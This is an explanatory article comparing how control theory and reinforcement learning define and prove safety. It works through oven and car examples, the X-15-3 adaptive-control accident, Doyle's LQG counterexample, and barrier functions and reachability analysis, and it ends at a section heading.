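# How control theorists and machine learning researchers have disagreed over what counts as safety

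## The two fields and the safety constraints they use

Control theory is the branch of engineering and applied mathematics that studies how to keep a machine or process behaving as intended by measuring it and correcting it. Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Both produce a rule that turns measurements into actions, and engineers now apply both to robots, drones and vehicles, where a wrong action can hurt somebody. Researchers in the two fields disagree on two independent questions: what property a safe system must have, and what evidence should convince people that a system has it.

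### The feedback loop

In a kitchen oven, a sensor measures the temperature, a controller compares it with the desired temperature and sets the heater, the heater warms the oven, and the sensor measures again. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, on the companion site to a control textbook by Karl Åström and Richard Murray, treats this cycle of sensing, computation and actuation as the central concept of control.

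El Mabsout (2022), in *Survey on safe robot control via learning*, works the oven through as an example. An oven drifts towards a resting temperature at a speed proportional to the remaining gap, and the heater raises that resting temperature. Suppose that the oven would end up at 70°F with the heater off and at 470°F with the heater fully on, and that it closes a tenth of the gap each minute. Then

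$$x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.1\,[\,70 + 400\,u(k) - x(k)\,] + w(k).$$

Here $x(k)$ is the state, the temperature at minute $k$. The action $u(k)$ is the heater setting, between 0 and 1, and $w(k)$ is a disturbance, such as somebody opening the door. The equation as a whole is the model. In general form it reads

$$x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)),$$

and the same line describes a walking robot once $x$ lists the angle and speed of every joint. RL researchers usually write the model as a probability distribution over the next state, which amounts to the same thing. The rule $u(k) = \pi(x(k))$ that picks the action is a controller to a control theorist and a policy to an RL researcher.

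The designer also needs a way to score behaviour. Control theorists attach a cost to each step, for instance the squared distance from the target plus the energy used, and minimise the total. RL researchers attach a reward to each step and maximise the total, often with a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later steps count for less. A reward is a cost with its sign reversed, but the two conventions suit different tasks. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*, a tutorial by researchers from both fields, Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) note that a control problem usually has a target state where the cost is zero. Their running example from RL has no such target, because a simulated two-legged robot, the Half-Cheetah, must run as far as it can in a fixed time.

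### Stability, robustness and the linear-quadratic regulator

El Mabsout's example controller holds the heater at one constant setting. With the numbers above that setting is 0.325, and the oven settles at 200°F from any starting temperature. A system is stable if it stays near a desired state or returns to it. Writing $e(k) = x(k) - 200$ for the error, the stronger version (return) requires that, without disturbances,

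$$e(k) \to 0 \quad \text{as } k \to \infty.$$

Control theorists usually prove this with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and never rises as the system runs. If it falls at every step when the system is off target, the system returns to the target. For the oven, the size of the error is a Lyapunov function, because it shrinks by a tenth every minute.

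The constant setting depends on the model being right. If the heating element ages, so that full power leads only to 370°F, the oven settles at 167.5°F and the controller never reacts. A controller that uses the sensor, $u = 0.325 + 0.01\,(200 - x)$, brings the same aged oven to about 192°F. Robustness means that a guarantee or a level of performance survives errors of this kind. For stability the requirement is

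$$\text{the closed loop is stable for every } f \in D,$$

where $D$ is the set of models that the designer considers possible. This has a price. As Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, explain, a robust controller prepares for the worst case in $D$, so a generous $D$ usually means poor performance.

Feedback can also make errors worse. If the factor in the new oven is raised from 0.01 to 0.06, an error of 2 degrees too cold becomes 3 degrees too hot a minute later and 4.5 degrees too cold a minute after that. The swings keep growing until the heater hits its limits.

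So the designer needs a way to choose the factor. For linear systems, $x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k)$, the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) provides one. It is the controller that minimises

$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \left( x(k)^\top Q\, x(k) + u(k)^\top R\, u(k) \right),$$

where the designer picks the matrix $Q$ to price deviations from the target and $R$ to price effort. Rudolf Kalman published the complete solution in 1960: the best action is always a fixed multiple of the state, $u = -Kx$, and a matrix equation named after Riccati yields $K$. In the oven, measure $x$ and $u$ as departures from 200°F and 0.325. If a squared degree costs 1 and a squared unit of heater setting costs about 3,640, the best factor comes out at 0.01. The total cost still to come is then about $1.8\,e^2$, and it falls at each step by exactly the cost paid in that step. It is therefore a Lyapunov function too. Vernade and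 colleagues stress this alignment: in the LQR problem, optimality and stability come together.

The LQR formula, however, cannot express a limit such as "never above 400°F", because it penalizes high temperatures but doesn't forbid them. El Mabsout distinguishes this kind of limit from stability. An oven whose temperature wanders forever between 150°F and 390°F stays within the limit but is not stable. An oven can also be stable and still break the limit, for example by reaching 410°F before it settles at 200°F.

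### Dynamic programming, the common ancestor

The mathematics that the fields share dates from the 1950s. Åström and Kumar (2014), in *Control*, a history of the field, describe how Richard Bellman took up the problem of making decisions in many stages, which interested the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with US Air Force backing. His method, dynamic programming, works backwards. If one knows the lowest achievable future cost from every temperature at 12:30, one can find the best heater setting for every temperature at 12:29, and so on back to the start. When costs and dynamics do not change over time and the total stays finite, the recursion becomes

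$$V(x) = \min_u \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, c(x,u) + V(f(x,u,w)) \,\right],$$

with $c$ the cost of one step and $V$ the cost still to come. For an oven this is a small table. For a robot whose state has twelve numbers, at a hundred values each, the table has $10^{24}$ entries. Bellman named this growth the curse of dimensionality.

The recursion also requires the model $f$. For cases where the designer does not know $f$, Bellman proposed adding the uncertainty about the model to the state, so that the controller values an action partly for what it reveals about the model. The computation was infeasible in practice. In *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again*, Matni, Proutiere and colleagues (2019) trace modern RL to the approximations researchers devised to avoid it.

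Christopher Watkins arrived from another direction. In a recollection that forms part of Royal Holloway's *Turing Award 2025*, he describes reading a 1983 paper by Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson on a program that learned to balance a pole. He could find no theory that explained why it worked until he came across a 1962 book by Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus in his company's library. The book assumed complete knowledge of the problem. Watkins asked what a small animal could do if it lived inside the problem and saw only one state at a time. The result was Q-learning, which keeps an estimate $Q(x,u)$ of the total future reward from taking action $u$ in state $x$. After each step, with reward $r$ and next state $x'$, it corrects the estimate by a fraction $\beta$ of its error:

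$$Q(x,u) \leftarrow Q(x,u) + \beta\,\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(x',b) - Q(x,u) \,\right].$$

Experience takes the place of the model.

In *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, presented at the American Control Conference in Boston, Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) explained to control engineers how reinforcement learning (RL) relates to their field. They divided control problems into tracking, where the system must follow a given path and stability is the main issue, and optimisation, where the designer states only what to maximise or minimise. Optimisation suits a walking robot because nobody can write down the right path for each leg, but a designer can ask for forward motion, balance and no damage. They also separated indirect methods, which estimate a model and then compute a controller from it, from direct methods, which skip the model. They classed RL as a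 direct method for optimisation when the system's dynamics are unknown. They conceded that engineers had lately paid less attention to optimisation than to tracking and regulation, which were easier to analyse and gave more reliable controllers in many applications.

Sutton and colleagues also report a guarantee from Watkins, who had shown that Q-learning converges to the optimal values with probability one in problems with finitely many states and actions, if the learner keeps trying every action in every state. For the oven, this includes trying full power at 399°F. Sutton and colleagues call the condition weak because any successful method would have to meet it.

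### Physical plants and simulators

That condition is easy to meet on a computer but expensive to meet in a factory, which largely explains why the fields separated. The control of machines is much older than dynamic programming. James Watt patented a speed governor for the steam engine in 1788, and by Åström and Kumar's account England had more than 75,000 governors by 1868. Feedback sometimes made these machines unstable, and that same year James Clerk Maxwell showed how to determine from the roots of an equation whether a governed engine would be stable. Control theorists inherited the study of systems that were expensive, already running and liable to break.

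RL developed mostly in computer science. One of its early successes, TD-Gammon (1995), reached the level of a world-class backgammon player by playing against itself, and the games it lost during training harmed nobody. Vernade and colleagues point to the different settings in which the two fields worked. RL researchers could run millions of interactions in a simulator, often with no stability or safety requirement, so they came to care about how fast an algorithm learns and how good its final policy is. Engineers working with physical plants often put stability, safety and robustness before optimality.

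The two fields had little contact for a long time. In *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, Recht (2018) defines RL as the use of past data to improve the future manipulation of a dynamical system, and remarks that a control engineer would take this for a definition of control theory. But he found the two communities "practically disjoint". The division between control theorists working with plants and RL researchers working with simulators is now partly out of date, since RL researchers increasingly work on physical machines and control theorists increasingly use learned components.

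### Three strengths of safety constraint

Brunke and colleagues wrote their review partly to give both fields a common vocabulary. Its most useful part is a scale of three safety levels. Each level uses a constraint function $c_j$, which is zero or negative when the system respects limit $j$. For the oven, $c = x - 400$.

The strongest level is a guarantee. At every time $k$ and for every limit $j$,

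$$c_j(x(k), u(k), w(k)) \le 0.$$

This is a hard constraint, so it must hold whatever disturbance $w$ occurs. The designer has to assume some bound on $w$, because no controller could guarantee the constraint if $w$ could be arbitrarily large.

The middle level asks for the same inequality with a stated probability:

$$\Pr\left[\, c_j(x(k), u(k), w(k)) \le 0 \,\right] \ge p_j.$$

When $p_j = 1$, the formula becomes the hard constraint. It applies to each moment and each limit separately, so it is weaker than it looks. An oven that has a 0.99 probability of being within its limit at each of sixty one-minute checks will stay within it at all sixty only about 55% of the time if the failures are independent, and possibly as little as 40% if they are not.

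At the lowest level the system only encourages safe behaviour. One method is to soften the limit to $c_j \le \epsilon_j$ and penalize any $\epsilon_j$ above zero. Control theorists do this too, because if a disturbance has already pushed the oven to 405°F, a planner with a hard limit has no permitted plan. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes that in convex problems, a mathematically well-behaved class, a large enough penalty gives exactly the hard-constrained solution whenever one exists.

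The other method, common in RL, limits the expected total:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} c_j(x(k), u(k), w(k)) \,\right] \le d_j.$$

Here $c_j$ normally measures only violations, since otherwise cool minutes would offset hot ones, and $d_j$ is a budget. RL researchers call a problem with such budgets a constrained Markov decision process. Let $c$ be 1 for each minute above 400°F and let the budget be 0.1 per evening. A controller meets this budget if it overheats the oven for one minute every tenth evening. It also meets the budget if it overheats the oven for ten minutes on one evening in a hundred, and the oven may start a fire that evening. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) makes the general objection that a small expected cost can coexist with a substantial probability of an unsafe run.

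Meeting the budget ensures that at least 90% of evenings are free of violations, because the share of evenings with any violation cannot exceed the average number of minutes in violation per evening. The converse does not hold, since a controller that keeps 95% of evenings free of violations but overheats the oven for twenty minutes on each of the others averages one minute per evening, ten times the budget. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally that a suitable cost can make the cumulative constraint imply the probabilistic one, but that the two are not equivalent.

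When Brunke and colleagues sorted the literature by this scale, methods that start from a prior model and learn what it leaves uncertain typically reached the upper two levels. So did methods that restrict or override a learned controller's actions, for example with a barrier function, which can be used to prove that the state never leaves a safe set. RL methods without a prior model mostly encouraged safety.

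### The property and the evidence for it

The scale ranks properties but doesn't specify how to show that a system has one. According to Vernade and colleagues, control researchers typically expect a valuable contribution to come with a formal certificate, a mathematical guarantee of stability or safety. RL researchers typically judge a method by its performance on standard benchmarks or on complex tasks that classical methods can't handle.

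Any of the safety properties can be either proved or tested. One can prove that an expected cost stays within its budget, although that is a weak property. One can also test a hard limit by running the oven for a thousand evenings and checking whether it ever passes 400°F. If it never does, the test supports, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 0.3% on similar evenings, so the conclusion is probabilistic even though the constraint is hard. A proof that the oven never passes 400°F establishes the hard constraint itself, but only for ovens that obey the model. A relay stuck in the "on" position is outside the model and heats the oven to 470°F whatever the controller commands.

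## Accidents and counterexamples that led control theorists to demand proofs

Control theorists did not always insist on proofs. Around 1960, aircraft engineers built controllers that retuned themselves in flight, and test pilots flew with them before anyone could prove the controllers were stable.

A tail surface that turns an aircraft sharply in dense air hardly affects it in thin air. A controller like the oven's, which multiplies the error by a fixed factor called the gain, will therefore be too weak at high altitude or too strong at low altitude. Engineers therefore built adaptive controllers, which monitor their own performance and change their gain, or other parameters, as they run.

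### The MIT rule

Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace one of the earliest recipes to work by Whitaker and colleagues in 1958. It became known as the MIT rule. The controller compares the aircraft with a reference model, which calculates how the aircraft ought to respond. If $e$ is the difference between the two and $\theta$ is the adjustable parameter, the rule moves $\theta$ down the gradient of the squared error:

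$$\dot\theta = -k\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}e^2\right) = -k\,e\,\frac{\partial e}{\partial\theta}.$$

The constant $k$ sets the speed of adaptation. Neural networks learn by the same kind of gradient step.

Delay can make the rule unstable. Suppose that a command $r$ produces a turning rate $b\theta r$, and that the right parameter value is $\theta^*$. Then $e = br(\theta - \theta^*)$, and the parameter error shrinks at the rate $kb^2r^2$. If the error measurement arrives $\tau$ seconds late, the rule becomes

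$$\dot\theta(t) = -kb^2r^2\,\left[\theta(t-\tau) - \theta^*\right],$$

and it goes on correcting an error that has already disappeared. The resulting swings die out only if $kb^2r^2\tau < \pi/2$. With an adaptation rate of 1 per second, the loop tolerates a delay of up to 1.57 seconds. If the pilot doubles the command, the rate quadruples and the tolerable delay falls to 0.39 seconds. So a controller can behave well through many gentle manoeuvres and go unstable in a sharp one.

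### The MH-96 controller

The best-known adaptive controller of the period, the MH-96 from Minneapolis-Honeywell, worked on a different principle. It flew on the X-15-3, one of three X-15 rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force released from under the wing of a B-52 bomber at 45,000 feet. The other two X-15s used fixed gains.

NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains the design. The MH-96 turned the pilot's stick movement into a desired rate of pitch or roll, multiplied the difference between the desired and actual rates by a gain, and moved the tail surfaces accordingly. It raised the gain until the loop began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability. A circuit called the gain changer then tried to hold it there by computing

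$$y = |G_f\,\delta| - k_{\text{set}},$$

where $\delta$ is the controller's output, $G_f$ is a filter that passes only the frequencies at which the oscillation should appear, and $k_{\text{set}}$ is the permitted amplitude. The circuit lowered the gain when $y$ was positive and raised it when $y$ was negative. As the air thinned and the tail surfaces lost their effect, the gain rose to compensate, and nobody had to measure the air.

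But the gain changer reacted to oscillations regardless of their cause. *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, by the NASA engineers Thompson and Welsh, describes how turbulence, electrical noise and the pilot's own movements contained the same frequencies and made the circuit cut the gain too far. A large, slow signal could instead saturate the electronics and mask the oscillation, and the gain then kept rising until the tail surfaces were swinging as fast as their hydraulics allowed, 26 degrees per second. Engineers call such a self-sustaining oscillation a limit cycle.

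NASA's engineers had encountered this speed limit in the ground simulator before the first flight. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll, because the same tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and the pitch commands left no movement for roll. The record was otherwise very good. In 65 flights NASA counted only two persistent failures that affected performance, and pilots found the aircraft better outside the atmosphere than the fixed-gain versions. None of the first 64 flights ended in a crash, which implies with 95% confidence that the loss rate on similar flights is below about 4.6% per flight.

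### The last flight of the X-15-3

*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr) reconstructs the 65th flight almost second by second. Major Michael Adams dropped from the B-52 at 10:30:07 on 15 November 1967. One minute later, at about 90,000 feet, an electric motor in the right wingtip pod began to arc. The motor drove a probe for measuring shock waves. According to NASA (2015), the off-the-shelf motor had flown at lower altitudes without trouble, and the designers did not know that it contained a high-voltage part that would arc in thin air. The arcing disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes.

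Warning lights for the flight computer and instruments came on. The noise also reached the gain changer, which repeatedly cut the gain. This was more serious at high altitude, where the tail has no effect and small rocket thrusters steer the aircraft. The MH-96 switched on these thrusters based on the gain, so they now worked only intermittently.

At 10:31:34 Adams switched his main attitude instrument from its normal mode to a precision mode that pilots used only occasionally. He then began a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre, which exceeded the specified bank angles, and the nose started to drift slowly right. At 10:33:05 he took direct control of the thrusters with his left hand. Barshi and colleagues find that his inputs would have suited the instrument's normal mode, so he probably misread it. He also forgot to disengage the MH-96. Twenty seconds later ground control told him that he was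 in "real good shape". The controllers had seen erratic data since the arcing began but could not see his heading. Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft* notes that the accident board later recommended a heading indicator for the control room.

At 10:34:01 Adams reported a spin. The aircraft came out of it 29 seconds later, upside down in a 45-degree dive. Seven seconds after that, the MH-96 went into a limit cycle. Within another 17 seconds the aircraft began to break up, and Adams was killed.

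Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call the accident the first and only loss of crew on an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system, but the controller was not the only cause. Barshi and colleagues identify the untested motor as the trigger, and think the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had aborted it at the first clear signs of malfunction. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, add that the electrical, control and instrument failures together shaped the pilot's decisions. Popular Science reports that investigators also blamed vertigo. Barshi and colleagues treat that as speculation, and find no evidence that disorientation impaired Adams during the climb or the experimental manoeuvres.

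The MH-96 contributed more to the last half minute of the accident, when it caused the oscillation that broke the aircraft after the pilot had escaped the spin. Engineers knew that it tended to oscillate near maximum gain and had considered this harmless, but that was true only as long as nothing else went wrong.

### Whether a provably stable controller would have coped

In 2008 Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft and the MH-96 in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*. They represented the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface, starting 80 seconds into the run. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, fell into a spinning dive and developed a limit cycle, much as the real one had. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin.

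They then replaced the MH-96 with what they call a provably correct controller. Its foundation is a set of linear-quadratic controllers, each designed for one of ten points along the planned trajectory. On top of these sits an adaptive part, which adjusts its parameters $\theta$ by

$$\dot\theta = -\Gamma\,\omega\,e_u^\top P B,$$

plus a term that keeps $\theta$ bounded. Here $\omega$ contains the measured state, $\Gamma$ sets the adaptation speed, $B$ describes how the control surfaces affect the aircraft, and $P$ comes from a Lyapunov function. The error $e_u$ leaves out whatever part of the tracking error arises because a surface has reached its deflection limit. With the same fault, this controller kept the aircraft stable and completed the flight.

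Dydek and colleagues conclude that with such controllers all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe. Their evidence is much narrower, because they simulate only one trajectory, with and without one fault. That fault, a weakened tail surface, is also a guess, since NASA's accounts describe corrupted electrical signals instead. The new controller depends on measurements of angle of attack and sideslip, which were unreliable at high altitude even without a sparking motor, according to NASA's 1971 report. The simulation also replaces the pilot with an automatic loop, so it doesn't account for a pilot misreading an instrument.

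The simulated actuators differ from the real ones too. Dydek and colleagues limit each surface's movement to 30 degrees either way but describe no limit on its speed. The real surfaces needed more than a second to travel 30 degrees, and this speed limit was central to the fatal oscillation. Jeb Orr, who worked on NASA's review, warned in the agency's account that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed the limit cycle. The reviewers analysed it with describing functions, an early twentieth-century technique that replaces a nonlinear component with an approximate gain and phase shift, both dependent on the size of the oscillation.

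The simulation supports a smaller claim, that the new design tolerates a severe loss of control effectiveness that makes the reconstructed MH-96 fail. The new design also coordinates pitch, roll and yaw, which the MH-96 handled in separate loops that competed for the same control surfaces. The journal version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), is more careful, offering "how and what if" scenarios of what might have led to the crash. It won an outstanding paper award from the IEEE Control Systems Society in 2011.

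### Doyle's counterexample

This redesign was based on the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), which had seemed unusually tolerant of errors in the model. Michael Safonov and Michael Athans showed in 1977 that an LQR controller has a wide gain margin, meaning that it remains stable even if the actuator pushes only a little over half as hard as the model assumes, or many times harder. Their result applies in continuous time, when the whole state is measured exactly.

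Sensors on most real systems measure only part of the state, so engineers usually estimate the whole state with a Kalman filter, which runs the model alongside the system and corrects its estimate with each noisy measurement. Feeding that estimate into an LQR controller gives the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller, which minimises the expected cost when the noise is Gaussian. John Doyle's two-page paper *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators* (1978), whose full abstract is "There are none," showed that the LQG controller, unlike the LQR, has no guaranteed margins.

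Doyle's example has a state of two numbers, an action $u$ and one noisy measurement $z$:

$$\dot x_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_2 + u + w, \qquad z = x_1 + v.$$

The designer minimises the average of $q(x_1+x_2)^2 + u^2$ and assumes that the disturbance $w$ is $\sigma$ times as intense as the measurement noise $v$. The optimal controller gain is then $g = 2+\sqrt{4+q}$, and the optimal filter gain is $d = 2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}$. Suppose that the actuator really delivers $m$ times the commanded action. The loop can be stable only if

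$$1 - \frac{d+g-4}{2dg} \;<\; m \;<\; 1 + \frac{1}{dg}.$$

With $q = \sigma = 60$, both gains equal 10 and $m$ must lie between 0.92 and 1.01. An actuator just over 1% stronger than modeled makes the optimal controller unstable. Increasing $q$ and $\sigma$ can make the range arbitrarily narrow.

Many LQG controllers are robust in practice, but after Doyle's paper a designer could no longer infer robustness from optimality and had to check it separately. That problem helped start the field of robust control.

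### Stable adaptation and the example of Rohrs and colleagues

Adaptive control had its own proofs by then. The search for them was under way before the X-15-3 crash, which became a famous example of why they were needed. The chronology by Annaswamy and Fradkov includes papers from 1963, 1965 and 1966 that helped replace the MIT rule's gradient approach with Lyapunov's method. The dates therefore only partly support *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* (Dydek, 2007), which attributes the field's focus on stability to early failures such as the X-15-3.

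A simple case shows how these proofs work. Let

$$\dot y = a\,y + 2u, \qquad u = -ky, \qquad \dot k = \gamma y^2,$$

where $y$ should go to zero, the designer does not know $a$, and the controller raises its gain $k$ whenever $y$ is off target. Choose any constant $k^*$ large enough that $2k^* > a$, and define

$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}y^2 + \tfrac{1}{\gamma}(k-k^*)^2, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \dot V = -(2k^*-a)\,y^2.$$

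So $V$ never rises, and it falls whenever $y$ is not zero. Therefore $y$ goes to zero for any value of $a$. The controller does not need the value of $k^*$, which appears only in the proof.

The proof assumes that the first equation is complete apart from the unknown $a$, and that nothing disturbs the system. In 1982 Charles Rohrs, Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein examined what happens when these assumptions fail slightly. In their best-known example $a = -1$, and the action reaches the system through a fast lag that the designer has left out of the model. Control theorists call such omissions unmodelled dynamics. The action that actually arrives, $p$, obeys

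$$\ddot p + 30\,\dot p + 229\,p = 229\,u,$$

which amounts to a delay of roughly 0.13 seconds. Without the lag, every positive gain is stable. With it, any gain above about 17 produces growing oscillations. And the rule $\dot k = \gamma y^2$ can only push the gain upwards. A persistent disturbance, however small, keeps $y$ from settling at zero, so $k$ creeps up, perhaps for a long time without visible trouble, until it passes the limit. Rohrs and colleagues found that a command oscillating at certain frequencies could also drive the gain up.

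Researchers quickly developed repairs. A dead zone stops adaptation when the error is no larger than the disturbances the designer expects. Leakage changes the rule to $\dot k = \gamma y^2 - \lambda k$, so that the gain decays when there is little error to correct. Annaswamy and Fradkov compare such changes to regularisation in machine learning, which discourages extreme parameter values. Other researchers kept the original rule and required the commands to vary enough for the controller to learn the true parameters. The modified rules usually guarantee only that the error stays within a bound, whereas the original proof guaranteed that it would vanish.

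Flight experience and stability proofs had now both misled control theorists. The X-15-3 had flown 64 times before it met the combination of faults that its controller could not handle. The stability proofs were mathematically correct, but they covered simpler systems than engineers would build. Control theorists kept demanding proofs, and began to demand that they hold despite disturbances and errors in the model. Critics of safety proofs for learned controllers still object that the proofs assume simpler systems than the real ones.

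### Neural networks on an F-15

NASA returned to adaptive flight with its Intelligent Flight Control System, a programme with Boeing that ran from 1999 to 2009 and used a modified F-15B fighter. Emami, Castaldi and colleagues (2026) describe two phases of the programme in *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control*. In the first, neural networks estimated how the aircraft responded to its controls. The early flights used networks trained in advance. From 2003 the networks also learned in flight, but the flight controls did not make full use of what the networks had learned.

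The second phase, with test flights from 2006 to 2008, used a network that learned during flight and adjusted the commands directly. NASA compared the aircraft with and without the network. Under structural damage, the network notably improved pitch control. Under control-surface faults, the results ranged from slightly better pitch response to occasional oscillations in roll, which the pilot's corrections reinforced. The engineers then considerably improved performance by adding dead zones and a factor that shrank the network's weights, much like the repairs that followed Rohrs's example. The control theorist Hovakimyan draws a similar lesson from US Air Force programmes of the 1990s and early 2000s, in which fast adaptation produced high-frequency oscillations in the control signal.

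These flights left NASA with a verification problem, because nobody could predict well how the network would behave in faults and flight conditions the tests had not covered. Flight engineers usually check a controller by computing how much extra gain or delay it can absorb before it becomes unstable. Dydek explains that these calculations did not help because they assume a linear system, and an adaptive controller is deliberately nonlinear while it adapts. It tends to adapt when the aircraft is manoeuvring hard or has just been damaged. In 2009 NASA began a successor project to develop simpler adaptive controllers and methods to verify them.

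NASA's Space Launch System, a rocket for carrying crews beyond Earth orbit, has an adaptive controller that borrows from the MH-96. It raises the gain when the tracking error is excessive and lowers it when unwanted frequencies appear, but it works on top of a conventional fixed-gain controller. NASA describes the algorithm as simple, predictable and directly tied to classical stability margins. In 2013 the software flew an F/A-18 fighter, its pitch response matched to the rocket's, through more than 100 test trajectories.

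## What a proof of safety shows and what it assumes

A stability proof guarantees that a system ends up where it should, but the system may hit something on the way. To show that it never enters a forbidden region, control theorists need a different proof. Consider a car that drives straight at a wall. Let $s$ be its distance from the wall, $v$ its speed towards the wall and $u$ its braking, where a negative $u$ means that the car speeds up. Then

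$$\dot s = -v, \qquad \dot v = -u, \qquad -5 \le u \le 5 \ \text{m/s}^2.$$

At 20 m/s, full braking stops the car after 4 seconds and 40 metres. In general the car needs $v^2/(2\times 5)$ metres.

### Lyapunov functions

Suppose that a controller should park the car 10 metres from the wall. Write $e = s - 10$, and let the controller brake by $u = 0.5v - 0.25e$, so that the car moves as if a spring pulled it to the parking spot and a damper slowed it down. The function

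$$V = \tfrac12 v^2 + \tfrac18 e^2, \qquad \text{with} \qquad \dot V = -\tfrac12 v^2,$$

is a Lyapunov function, since it is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and never rises. It falls whenever the car is moving, and this controller lets the car rest only at the target, so the car ends up parked.

The same function yields a safety proof. A car that touches the wall has $e = -10$, so its $V$ is at least 12.5. Since $V$ never rises, a car that starts with $V$ below 12.5 never touches the wall. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, point out that every Lyapunov function provides a family of such barriers. Checking the proof means confirming that $\dot V$ is never positive in the region and that the controller never commands more braking than the car can deliver. Inside this region it commands at most 3.5 m/s².

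However, the proof covers few cars. At 10 metres from the wall, it covers speeds up to 5 m/s, although the brakes could stop a car from 10 m/s there. At 20 m/s, $V$ is at least 200, so this function gives no guarantee at any distance. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) explains that safety proofs of this kind are too restrictive because they also keep the system inside every smaller region it enters around the target, which safety does not require.

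### Invariant sets

A set is invariant if the controlled system never leaves it once inside. It is control invariant if some permitted controller can keep the system inside. Ames and colleagues trace the standard test to Mitio Nagumo in the 1940s. Describe the set as all states where a smooth function $h$ is zero or positive. As long as the slope of $h$ does not vanish on the boundary, the set is invariant exactly when

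$$\dot h(x) \ge 0 \quad \text{wherever } h(x) = 0.$$

For the car, the obvious choice $h = s$ gives the set of states in which it is not yet past the wall, but no controller can make this set invariant. On the boundary, $\dot h = -v$, which does not depend on braking and is negative for any car still moving towards the wall. For example, a car doing 20 m/s at 30 metres from the wall is in the set, but even under full braking it will hit the wall two seconds later at 10 m/s.

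Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, use the term viability kernel for the set of states from which some controller can avoid failure forever. It is the largest safe set. For a car moving towards the wall, it contains the states where

$$h = s - \frac{v^2}{10} \ge 0, \qquad \text{and there} \qquad \dot h = -v\left(1 - \frac{u}{5}\right).$$

Full braking makes $\dot h$ zero, so it passes Nagumo's test. The set "distance at least $v^2/(2\times\text{braking})$" is control invariant.

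### Control barrier functions

Nagumo's test concerns only the boundary, and a controller that waits for the boundary has to brake at the last moment. Some earlier barrier methods went to the other extreme and required $\dot h \ge 0$ throughout the set. Under that rule a car doing 20 m/s with a clear kilometre ahead would have to brake fully at once. The modern definition, which Ames and colleagues set out, lets $h$ shrink, but more slowly as it approaches zero. A function $h$ is a control barrier function if at every state some permitted action achieves

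$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. With $\alpha(h) = h$, the car has to brake by at least

$$u \ge 5\left(1 - \frac{h}{v}\right).$$

At 20 m/s this means no braking at 60 metres, 2.5 m/s² at 50 metres and the full 5 m/s² at 40 metres. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) proves in one line that such a rule keeps the car safe. On the boundary $\alpha(h)$ is zero, so the condition reduces to Nagumo's. Ames and colleagues also give a converse for closed and bounded sets. If any controller can keep the system inside such a set, then $h$ satisfies the condition for some $\alpha$.

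Checking a barrier function means showing that a suitable action exists at every state in the set. When the action enters the model linearly, as it does here, only the extreme actions need testing at each state. For the car, this takes one line of algebra, because full braking always works. For most robots, there are too many states and the formulas are too complicated to check by hand.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

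The barrier method requires the engineer to guess $h$, whereas Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes it from the model. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) is a tutorial that introduces the method. The calculation starts from the failure and works backwards in time, as Bellman's dynamic programming does. For example, a car that brakes fully from 20 m/s hits the wall within one second if it starts less than 17.5 metres away. That distance rises to 30 metres for two seconds, 37.5 for three and 40 for four, then stays at 40 because the car has stopped.

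The method treats the problem as a game between the controller and a disturbance $w$, which tries to cause the crash. Let $g(x)$ measure the distance from failure, here simply $s$, and let $G(t,x)$ be the smallest value that $g$ will reach between time $t$ and time 0 if both sides play as well as possible. Then

$$\min\left\{ \frac{\partial G}{\partial t} + \max_u \min_w \nabla G \cdot f(x,u,w),\;\; g(x) - G \right\} = 0, \qquad G(0,x) = g(x).$$

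States with positive $G$ are safe for that period. For the car without disturbances, $G$ settles at $s - v^2/10$, which previously had to be guessed. If a slope or a tailwind can accelerate the car forward by up to 1 m/s², the same calculation gives $s - v^2/8$. Bansal and colleagues let the disturbance react to the controller's choice at every instant. Real wind doesn't do this, but a guarantee that holds against a disturbance that reacts also holds for any wind within the same limit.

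### When the brakes are weaker than the model

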